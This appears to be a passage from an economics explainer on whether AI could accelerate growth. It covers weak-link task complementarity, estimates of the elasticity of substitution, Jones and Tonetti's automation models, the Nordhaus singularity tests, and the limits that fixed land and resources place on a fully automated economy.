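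The next table applies the same reasoning to AI. It assumes that a third of the economy's tasks, measured by cost, become more productive, that σ across tasks is 0.5 and that workers stay in their jobs.

| Productivity in the affected third | Output gain by Hulten's rule | With the second-order term | Exact output gain | Those tasks' share of spending afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 31% |
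| 2 times | 26% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 115% | 20% | 43% | 5% |
| 100 times | 364% | −56% | 49% | 0.5% |

The methods give similar results for a 10% improvement. For a hundredfold improvement, Hulten's rule gives more than seven times the true gain, and adding the second-order term, which suits only moderate changes, gives a loss instead of a gain. Halving productivity in these tasks would reduce output by 25%, while doubling it would add only 20%. Jones concludes from this asymmetry that weak links delay AI's benefits but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because someone who used AI to disable one essential system, such as finance, could harm everything that depends on it.

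The correction is small for the ten-year forecasts. With σ at 0.5, the second-order term lowers Acemoglu's gain from 0.66% to about 0.58% and Aghion and Bunel's from 6.8% to about 5.7%. The correction also appears small in the most extreme of three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, in which AI affects half of all tasks, spreads to 60% of the cases where it could help and cuts their cost by 55%. The MIT Stone Center finds that multiplying these inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4% over six years, close to the 13.4% that Korinek and colleagues publish. Economists' disagreements about the next decade are therefore mainly about the inputs.

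Hulten's rule stays exact for changes of any size only when σ equals 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, because spending shares then stay constant. Anyone who applies the rule to very large improvements is therefore assuming that σ is 1, whether or not they say so.

### When some tasks become free

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and left all others unchanged. This assumption is unrealistic, but it puts an upper limit on what AI could add by improving those tasks, without requiring a forecast of how good AI will become. The idea that one poor component can limit a whole product is older. According to the blog Conversable Economist, Kremer developed an "O-ring" theory of economic development in 1993, partly inspired by the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

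A commuter spends 20 minutes on a train and 40 minutes walking. If the train ride took no time, her journey would take 40 minutes instead of 60, so she could make 1.5 journeys in the time one takes now. No train could improve on that, because she would still have to walk. When σ is 0.5, the same arithmetic applies to an economy, with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

Other values of σ need some algebra. Let M be the output of the tasks that AI takes over, N the output of the remaining tasks and Y total output. The standard constant-elasticity formula is

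Y^(−p) = a·M^(−p) + b·N^(−p), where p = (1 − σ)/σ

and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, each term on the right, divided by Y^(−p), equals that group's share of total cost. If the tasks AI takes over have cost share s, the remaining tasks have share 1 − s, so

b·N^(−p) = (1 − s)·Y^(−p)

Now let M become infinite. When σ is below 1, p is positive, and an infinitely large number raised to a negative power is zero. The term with M disappears, and the new level of output, Y*, satisfies

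Y*^(−p) = b·N^(−p) = (1 − s)·Y^(−p)

Raising both sides to the power −1/p gives Jones and Tonetti's result:

Y*/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The gain from making some tasks infinitely productive depends only on their present share of cost and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, making everything that software does infinitely productive would raise output by about 2%.

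Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Workers receive about two-thirds of national income, and if half of that pays for cognitive work, s is one-third. Making that third of the economy infinitely productive would raise output by 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5 and by 238% if it is 0.75. At 2% annual growth, the smallest of these gains would take about nine years and the largest about sixty.

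These figures hold the output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if the people AI replaced did no other work. Baqaee and Farhi also calculate the opposite case, in which workers move freely and are equally productive wherever they go. In the cognitive example, half of all labor, measured by pay, does cognitive work, so moving it doubles the labor in the remaining jobs. Machines do the other third of the economy's tasks, measured by cost, and the number of machines stays the same. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

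| σ | Free software | Free cognitive work, nobody changes jobs | Free cognitive work, everyone can change jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 4.68 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 54 |

In reality accountants would have to become nurses and electricians, so the gain would probably fall between the last two columns. If σ is 0.3, how easily people change jobs affects the gain about as much as raising σ to 0.5 would.

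As σ approaches 1, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows without limit. It is 1 when σ is 0.5, 9 when σ is 0.9 and 99 when σ is 0.99. With an exponent of 99, even free software would multiply output by more than seven. If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, so infinite productivity in any task, however minor, makes output infinite.

These enormous numbers depend on productivity being infinite, so when σ is close to 1 they are a poor guide to what any real AI would achieve. With σ equal to 1, software that became a million times more productive would raise output by only 32%. With σ at 0.9, a millionfold improvement in cognitive work would multiply output by 15, well short of the limit of 38. The economy gets close to its limit much sooner when σ is low. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold improvement already raises output by 49%, just below the limit of 50%.

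### How economists estimate σ

Most estimates concern substitution between capital and labor. Economists look at what firms do when wages change relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to that cost and firms respond by using 5% more capital per worker, σ is about 0.5. In its simplest form, the equation they fit is

log(K/L) = constant + σ · log(w/r)

where K is capital, L is labor, w is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital. Technology also changes how much capital firms want, so researchers have to separate its effect from the effect of prices.

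Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the Cobb-Douglas formula look reasonable. But the least precise estimates tended to be the largest, a sign of publication bias. A researcher with noisy data needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance, and can often find one by trying enough versions of the analysis. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5.

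Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to the studies they considered best. They preferred comparisons between industries to those between countries, and methods that use information about how firms choose capital as well as labor. This gave an estimate of 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.6. They admit that the choice of best methods is subjective, but correcting for publication bias alone puts the average well below 1. Different assumptions about technological change, perhaps the most obvious source of error, had little systematic effect on the estimates.

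The correction greatly lowers forecasts of how much AI would raise output. If σ is 0.9, the uncorrected average, free cognitive work multiplies output by 38 even if nobody changes jobs. If σ is 0.5, the corrected average, output rises by a factor of 1.5, or 1.8 at the top of the confidence interval.

The weak-links formula uses the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks, which differs from σ between capital and labor. When wages rise, firms shift away from tasks that need people and also automate more tasks. The usual estimates of σ between capital and labor include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper bound on σ between tasks and choose 0.3. Their argument is sound if the estimates cover a long enough period for firms to automate, but estimates of short-term responses would leave out much of that automation.

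Jones and Tonetti also cite the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown. This supports a σ below 1, though less clearly than they suggest, because computers' share rose in the late 1990s, when computing was also getting rapidly cheaper. New uses for computers push the share up while lower prices push it down, and the share alone doesn't show how strong each effect was.

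Substitutability also depends on what economists are comparing. Baqaee and Farhi note that sectors tend to be hard to substitute for one another, while firms within a sector are easy to substitute. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an economy in which a firm that makes consumer goods can buy more accounting and less bricklaying, and accountants and bricklayers can each change the inputs they use. The economy's overall σ combines both kinds of substitution, and it can change as spending moves between industries even if every underlying elasticity stays the same.

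### Methods nobody uses yet

Economists estimate σ from ordinary changes in wages and prices, but AI could make some tasks 99% cheaper. The weak-links formula assumes that σ is the same for a drop that large, which could be wrong. Suppose a warehouse can pay one guard $40 an hour to patrol, or 20 people $20 an hour each to watch cameras in every aisle. Watching the cameras costs $400 an hour, so nobody chooses it, and nobody would if it became 10% or even 50% cheaper. An economist studying those price changes would find no substitution and conclude that σ is zero. But once AI makes watching more than 90% cheaper, firms switch to cameras and no longer need the patrol. Similarly, in Hansen and Prescott's model, nobody built a factory until it became profitable.

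Substitution also takes time, because firms have to reorganize. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electrified factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with one central shaft driving every machine. Electricity did little for productivity until the 1910s, when smaller motors let each machine run independently and owners could arrange machines into assembly lines. An estimate of electricity's value based on its first few decades would have been far too low.

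In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) gives two more reasons why weak links might limit output less. First, inventors have the most to gain from improving the tasks that hold everything else back, but in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas apply to all tasks in the same general way. Second, AI may make people better at the work they keep, which the model excludes by treating people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task. If an AI system helps an electrician find a fault in half the time, the electrician's work remains essential but limits output less.

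Estimates of σ from past data could also be too high. Firms make the easiest substitutions first, so the last tasks left to people may be those that nothing else can replace. σ would then fall as automation spread, and the gains would be smaller than the formula suggests. Baqaee and Farhi warn that "the leap from micro-estimates to macro-effects can be hazardous", even when the micro-estimates are good.

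Output still has a limit if σ stays below 1 and some essential tasks do not improve, however good AI becomes at everything else and whether or not workers can change jobs. The height of that limit is much less certain, and the uncertainty grows as AI takes over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which people keep only the last 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or caring for a confused dementia patient at night. Infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by 3.6 if σ is 0.3, by 20 if it is 0.5 and by 8,000 if it is 0.75. After that, output per worker could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks.

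In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that σ stops mattering much once the weak links are no longer human labor. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects automation sooner. His growth forecast could be right even if σ is as low as Jones and Tonetti think, because their limit applies only while some essential tasks still need people.

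## Why the same history fits different futures

More than seventy years of American data on automation are consistent with both a future in which some essential tasks always need people and one in which machines eventually do everything. Economists call two models observationally equivalent when they match all the existing data equally well but predict different futures. The best-documented case comes from Jones and Tonetti, who measured how much automation contributed to past growth, built a model that reproduces those measurements, and ran it forward under different assumptions about the last few tasks left to automate.

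### What automation contributed

In the model, people and machines each get better at their own tasks, at different speeds. TFP growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + s · (machines' lead)

The baseline is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, plus any gains that aren't tied to particular tasks, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. Its contribution is proportional to s, capital's share of income, because machines do only part of the work.

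Firms automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing and has no term in the formula. The gain comes afterward, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti compare asking how much growth comes from automation to asking how much comes from new companies. The answer is very little if companies like Apple and Google count as new only in their first year, and nearly all if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

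Official statistics supply most of the numbers. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received an average of 35% of income. The statistics don't cover the automation rate, which is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti estimated it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, after considering hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry. They asked the tool to list at least 100 tasks that an industry has needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do, such as attaching tires in a car plant, and to estimate how far firms had automated each task in various years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of private-sector tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

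Automation makes labor more effective by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With σ across tasks at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% adds 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 2.4% a year. Labor's effectiveness grew by only 2.3% a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. The machines' lead therefore has to account for all of TFP growth, and since it has a weight of only about a third, it must be at least 3.6 percentage points a year. These bounds hold if firms tend to automate tasks that take more labor than average. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

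They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the same pace. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42% as it did. Slow human progress on the other tasks would have held the economy back, making TFP growth 87% lower. The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

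| Assumption | Baseline growth, at most | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half the automation rate | 1.1% | 0.1 points | a few percent |

A loss of 134% means TFP would have fallen. This figure requires the baseline to have shrunk by 0.9% a year for 73 years, a total decline of almost half. People have probably not become that much worse at their jobs, so either σ is below 0.5 or machines took over fewer tasks than ChatGPT estimated.

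The bottom row is more worrying. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case, but their formula implies that it could be as low as a few percent. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, ordinary improvement could explain nearly all past growth, and little evidence would remain that automation drove it. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. The estimated loss in that draft was essentially all of TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a loss of one percentage point a year is most of TFP growth but only half of the 2% annual growth in income per person.

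### Three futures from one past

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on finding new ideas. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They use a curve to describe how well machines suit each task, and fit it to the automated share of tasks and capital's share of income in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. These data cover only the tasks already automated, so they try three versions of the curve for the remaining tasks.

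| | Machines eventually do every task | People's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | 3% of tasks always need people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person in 2060, compared with constant growth | 13% higher | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Capital's share of income in the long run | 100% | about 36% | 0% |
| Growth in the long run | explodes | rises slowly toward 19% a year | falls to 0.5% a year |

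The three paths stay together for about 75 years, so an economist living in this simulated economy could collect perfect data until the 2090s without learning which future was coming. They take so long to separate because they differ mainly in what happens to the last 3% of tasks. People still do 19% of tasks, and if machines take over 1.7% of those each year, people will still do about 5% of tasks in 2098.

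Two of the long-run growth rates come from choices that the data hardly constrain. The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set by introspection. The 19% depends on how strongly growth feeds back into further growth, which they summarize in a number, Φ. With the population growing at 1% a year,

long-run growth = Φ · 1% ÷ (1 − Φ)

Their calibration gives Φ = 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19%. At Φ = 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, and at 1 or above there is no long-run rate because growth explodes. Their shortcut for estimating Φ includes ChatGPT's automation rate. Halving that rate lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%, which is slower than growth today.

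They also recalibrate the model to the American computer industry, where the machines' lead was 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6 and firms automated about 4% of the remaining tasks each year. If the whole economy behaved like that, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. Like Roodman's equation, the model must fail before income becomes infinite, but until then it describes growth far faster than any rich country has had.

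Unlike the others, this faster future doesn't describe the economy of the early 2020s. Its growth is already 4.2% at the start of the simulation in 2020, about twice the actual rate. It could still describe a later economy if AI made machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Jones and Tonetti treat their two calibrations as extremes and expect something in between.

The slow simulation has changed little between versions, but the fast one has changed more. In the slow simulation, income in 2060 was 19% above the constant-growth path in the January draft, 13% in the March draft and 15% in Jones's May slides. In the fast simulation, the computer case, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6% in March to 13% in May. Bayesian Investor thinks the same model would produce roughly his own, faster forecast if it used his assumptions. He disagrees mainly about when robots will be able to do general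 physical work, which he expects around 2030. He also notes that the data behind the automation rates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of general-purpose AI.

### The same output, different wages

Trammell and Korinek use a few lines of algebra to show that the same problem affects wage forecasts. Suppose today's economy follows

Y = [(A·K)^ρ + (B·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

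Here A is the productivity of capital, K, and B is the productivity of labor, L. The elasticity σ is the one between capital and labor. It is below 1 today, so ρ is negative. Now suppose AI makes machines perfect substitutes for people. Then σ becomes infinite, ρ becomes 1, and the formula reduces to

Y = A·K + B·L

One more worker adds B to output, so the wage is B. An economist who has estimated B from past data therefore seems able to forecast wages after full automation.

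But the same data also fit a formula with two more constants, a and c:

Y = [(A·K)^ρ + a·(c·B·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where c = a^(−1/ρ)

At today's value of ρ, the constants cancel:

a·(c·B·L)^ρ = a·c^ρ·(B·L)^ρ = a·a^(−1)·(B·L)^ρ = (B·L)^ρ

The two formulas therefore give the same output and the same wage for any amounts of capital and labor, and no quantity of data from the present regime can distinguish them. If ρ now rises to 1 while a and c stay where they were, the second formula becomes

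Y = A·K + a·c·B·L

and the wage is a·c·B. Since a can be any positive number, the forecast wage can be too.

For example, let σ be 0.5, so that ρ is −1 and c equals a. Let A·K be 3, B be 2 and L be 1. Workers then receive 60% of income, close to the actual US share.

| a and c | Output today | Wage today | Wage after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 2 |
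| 2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 8 |

With the same history and capital stock, full automation lowers the wage by about 30% in the first row and multiplies it by 11 in the last. When σ is below 1, a larger a means the economy needs more of what workers do, and a larger c means each worker does more of it. We can estimate only their combined effect from figures on output and pay.

In 2024 Korinek and Donghyun Suh calibrated a similar formula and found that wages rise as automation spreads, then fall, then stagnate at a low level once machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, because automating a few more tasks concentrates labor on the rest. The low final level is not robust, since an equally well-fitting calibration would give a different one. Better estimates of σ wouldn't help predict that level, but direct comparisons of what a person and a machine produce at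 the same task might, because once the two are perfect substitutes, a worker earns what it costs to rent the machines that could do the job.

### Rival models and doubts about all models

In response to the January draft, which presented only the slow case, Coey wrote that the model contained nothing specific to AI. A growth economist ten years earlier would have recognized all its parts. Besides arguing that inventors would aim at the tasks holding output back and that machines might help people with the work they keep, he makes three other points.

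He doubts that the parameters of research will stay fixed. In the calibration, each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping ideas growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research spending. AI might lower that multiple by helping scientists search and recombine earlier work. If it fell only from eight to seven, Φ would rise from 0.95 to just above 1, and the middle future in the table would end in an explosion. An economy that close to the threshold would take a very long time to explode, so this objection affects the distant future of the slow case much more than the next few decades. The objection is also a direct application of the Lucas critique, since a parameter estimated from human research may not describe research by machines.

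Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", a stock of AI labor that grows with investment, because the slow growth of human labor is what mainly limits growth in the model. In his version, digital workers can replace both people and machines within any task, which makes them mathematically another kind of capital. They therefore change the forecast only if they can do tasks that ordinary machines can't, or do the same tasks more cheaply. The argument then depends again on the far end of the curve, where there are no data.

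His last point is harder to answer within the existing model, which has a single stock of ideas. An idea that improves AI is therefore no different from one that improves tractors, and the model can't represent AI systems that speed up their own development.

Coey concedes that it's much easier to suggest such extensions than to build them, and quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model". That is a fair demand to make of a critic who offers a different number, but less fair to one who only argues for a wider range, because a critic can show that a forecast depends on an untested assumption without having a better one.

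*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, presents a rival model in which production generates data, which don't wear out. Data make machines better at the tasks they already do and let them take over new ones. Growth in this model explodes in finite time even when tasks are strongly complementary, each extra piece of data adds much less than the one before, and capital wears out quickly. With σ below 1, this happens only if machines eventually do every essential task, so the model assumes one of the three answers that Jones and Tonetti left open.

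Matt Clancy, who warned against taking models far from the setting they were built for, would not rely on a better model to settle the question. In the 2023 Asterisk debate, he and Tamay Besiroglu considered AI that could do most or all human work, and counted growth as explosive only if it lasted at least a decade. Ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% if such AI arrived, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

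Clancy and Besiroglu explained the steady growth of the twentieth century in different ways. Clancy used a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing things requires many tasks. Suppose machines take over 1% of these tasks each year, while each task takes 1% more work because ideas get harder to find. People whose tasks are automated move to the remaining ones, the two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2%. Besiroglu argued that human populations can grow by only a few percent a year, which limits how fast the number of people looking for ideas can grow. Both explanations fit the same record of steady growth. Clancy and Besiroglu agree that growth would explode if automation became complete or much faster, so most of their disagreement is about how AI would spread.

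Besiroglu expected automation to spread quickly, because one AI system can learn many tasks at once and computing power grows with investment. Even if a quarter of all tasks always remained beyond AI, he argued, automating the rest within a few decades could multiply output by ten or a hundred. Clancy replied that the economy has been automating for a long time and growth has not accelerated, even though people have had every incentive to work on the tasks that hold it back. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as licensing rules, crops that take a season to grow and experiments that take years. He thought each might be surmountable, but together they would keep growth below the explosive range.

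Clancy trusted growth models to show that AI would speed up growth, but not by how much. He added that if pure reasoning can't reveal much about a world transformed by new technology, then AI, which would supply a lot of reasoning, may also achieve less than people expect. His doubt about the size of the effect is well founded, but it doesn't justify being 80 to 90% sure that growth won't explode. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu called any probability of explosive growth between 25% and 75% a reasonable response to the conflicting evidence, and that range is easier to defend than either man's own figure.

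### Looking for early signs

If past data can't distinguish the possible futures, new data might. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus defined a singularity as a boundary beyond which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply, and listed signs that should appear as the economy approaches it. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth, for example, should have been speeding up but was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper's 2021 version, takes his conclusion to mean not before 2100.

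Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), now update Nordhaus's exercise every month. They kept three of his six tests: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information technology in capital. They dropped the tests for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor and for productivity gains that official statistics miss, because the data are hard to get.

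The sixth test looked for a rising ratio of capital to output, but they dropped it because they couldn't tell which way the ratio should move. Machines might accumulate before they raise output much, which would raise the ratio. But once machines can produce more machines without people, each unit of capital should produce more, which would lower the ratio. Two economists who both expected a singularity could therefore interpret the same rise in opposite ways.

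The tracker has twelve indicators. For each, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulate how the series might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence. These are the results for July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
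| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, output per hour and energy use; two measures of how far machines make goods without labor |
| Contradictory | None |

The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". If the twelve indicators were unrelated and no transformation were under way, chance alone would produce about two mild ratings and perhaps one strong one, so the total is a little higher than expected. But both strong ratings come from series that have been rising for decades. The test compares each series with its 2010 level, so the continuation of an old trend can produce a strong rating. Computing equipment has only returned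 to the share it had in the early 2000s, and no growth explosion followed then.

The neutral ratings for machine-made goods are more informative. One of the two measures is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ultimately goes to capital instead of labor, counted across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were building machines with no human work, which is the process behind most models of explosive growth. The share is flat or falling slightly.

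None of this shows that transformation is far away. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, output and the capital share stay the same across all three futures for 75 years, so a test that uses only those series can't tell them apart. Trammell and Korinek describe another economy that gives no warning. Firms in it can build robots that replace people, but robots are too expensive at first. Let α be the exponent on equipment in a Cobb-Douglas formula, and let θ be the amount of labor that a robot made from one unit of capital would supply. Robots become worth building once

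K/L > (1/θ) · α/(1 − α)

When α is one-third, the economy follows the Kaldor facts until capital per worker exceeds 1/(2θ). After that, capital and labor are perfect substitutes and growth accelerates. This is why Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

Theories in which AI automates research before it automates most other work also predict little warning, because research uses a small part of the economy's resources. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, and five more years at the same pace would multiply it by 64. Yet spending on all information-processing equipment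 is less than 2% of American GDP, so the number of researchers could grow enormously while capital's share of income and total investment barely changed. Productivity would rise only when firms began to use the virtual researchers' discoveries.

Even then, the first effects would be easy to miss. Suppose the products of automated research start at 0.1% of GDP and double every year while the rest of the economy grows at 2%. They would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.7 in the fourth. Total growth in the fourth year would still be below 3%, a rate the American economy has often reached without AI. Growth would then rise to about 3.4% in the fifth year and 7.3% in the seventh. Economists watching GDP would have only about two years between the first slightly unusual figure and growth more than three times the historical rate.

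## Full automation and the inputs that stay scarce

Weak links hold output back only while some essential tasks need people. Most growth models predict that growth would accelerate sharply if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines. The size of the acceleration depends on how fast machines can build more machines and on which other inputs stay scarce.

### Machines that build machines

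If machines can do whatever people do, the diminishing returns in Solow's model disappear, because each new machine brings its own labor. Output is then

Y = A·K + B·L

where A is the productivity of machines and B the productivity of people. Once machines are plentiful, B·L is a negligible part of the total and output is close to A·K, so economists call this the AK model. Doubling the number of machines doubles output. If owners save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year,

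change in K = s·A·K − d·K

growth rate of K = s·A − d

Nothing on the right-hand side of the second line falls as K rises, so growth never fades.

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose owners save 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. American capital, with people's help, now produces about 35% of its own value each year. If machines working alone could only match that, growth would be 0.2 × 0.35 − 0.05, or 2% a year, which is no acceleration. Growth would be 15% if A were 1, and 30% if A were 1.75.

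If machines also improve, the growth rate rises. With A starting at 1 and increasing by 2% a year, growth would go from 15% to 25% after 20 years and 35% after 35 years. *Data-Driven Automation* has a stronger version, in which A rises with output. If A is proportional to output raised to any positive power, growth becomes explosive. Trammell and Korinek show that growth still accelerates while A keeps rising, even if people save less as they get richer, unless extra consumption loses its appeal ever more steeply.

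Automation might extend only to building machines, while consumer industries still need people. Capital would then grow as fast as under full automation, but consumption would grow more slowly. If capital grows by 30% a year and consumer industries are Cobb-Douglas with a capital share of one-third, consumption grows by 10% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) in those industries is below 1, labor limits consumption however much capital grows.

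### When a costly robot pays for itself

Trammell and Korinek's threshold for building robots comes from comparing two uses of the same unit of capital. As equipment, it adds α·Y/K to output, where α is equipment's share of income. As a robot, it supplies θ units of labor, each of which adds (1 − α)·Y/L. Robots become worthwhile once

θ·(1 − α)·Y/L > α·Y/K

which rearranges to the threshold given earlier, K/L > (1/θ) · α/(1 − α). Since 1/θ is the price of a robot that can replace one worker, a robot pays, with α at one-third, once capital per worker exceeds half its price. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the labor force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. The table assumes that this figure grows by 2% a year and that robots never get any cheaper or better.

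| Price of a robot that replaces one worker | Capital per worker at which it pays | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $250,000 | Already passed |
| $1 million | $500,000 | 8 |
| $2 million | $1 million | 43 |
| $10 million | $5 million | 125 |
| $100 million | $50 million | 241 |

Multiplying the price by ten delays automation by only 116 years, because wages compound. In this model, steady growth eventually ends itself.

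Crossing the threshold wouldn't cause a boom, though. At the threshold price, a robot earns only the same return as other capital, which in the postwar United States was about 11% a year before depreciation. Saving a fifth of that would add 2.2% to the capital stock each year, less than most estimates of depreciation. Growth would rise slowly as technology raised the return. Fast growth requires robots that cost far less than the threshold price.

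Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much less. They let savings buy both AI workers and ordinary capital, hold technology fixed, and find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost per AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At 2023 hardware prices, and using a central estimate of the human brain's computing power, hardware to match a brain would cost $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, the hardware would cost $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. But hardware prices had been halving every two and a half years, a rate that cuts them tenfold in about eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. If the machines lose 30% of their value each year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%.

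All this assumes that a machine can do every essential task at some finite price. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy with an essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate. Automating that task never becomes worthwhile, however high wages rise, so production always needs people. If total computing power has a ceiling, a task that takes a very large but finite amount of computing to automate can have the same effect. This second case is more plausible, because human bodies do physical tasks with finite resources. Trammell and Korinek argue that inventing new tasks would not protect human work forever, because a machine with every human ability could do the new tasks too.

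### A fixed supply of land

Even a fully automated economy needs land, minerals and energy. Let X stand for everything the economy can accumulate, including robots, let W be a fixed supply of land, and let A now stand for TFP:

Y = A · X^a · W^(1−a)

In the long run X grows as fast as output, so

growth of Y = growth of A + a · growth of Y

growth of Y = growth of A ÷ (1 − a)

Long-run growth is therefore TFP growth divided by the fixed input's share of income. Before automation, with a constant population, labor counts as fixed too. The table assumes TFP growth of 1% a year.

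| Income share of inputs that can accumulate | Income share of fixed inputs | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 20% |
| 98% | 2% | 50% |

Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%. At that share, automation raises long-run growth from 1.5% to at least 20% without faster invention.

The formula gives the long-run growth rate, which can differ greatly from the rate just after automation. In the next table, TFP growth is still 1% and land's share is still 5%. Owners save 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year.

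| Yearly output per dollar of capital at the start | Growth at the start | After 50 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.35 | 3% | 6% | 20% |
| $1 | 15% | 17% | 20% |
| $2 | 34% | 26% | 20% |

For the first half-century, then, the productivity of the machines matters more than the scarcity of land.

### When land is essential

The calculation above uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which land's share stays at 5% however scarce land becomes relative to machines. If σ between land and everything else is below 1, land's share rises as the economy grows. For example, if σ is 0.5, land's share starts at 5% and doubles each time output doubles.

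| Output compared with today | Capital needed, compared with today | Land's share of income | Output gain from 1% more capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 6.3 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 10 | 19 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 19 | 361 | 95% | 0.05% |

Output can never pass 20 times its present level this way. The limit is the same as in the economy where people keep the last 5% of tasks, and it is just as sensitive to σ. Beyond that limit, output can grow only as fast as new technology gets more from each acre or unit of energy. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, growth slows even when machines do all the production and research.

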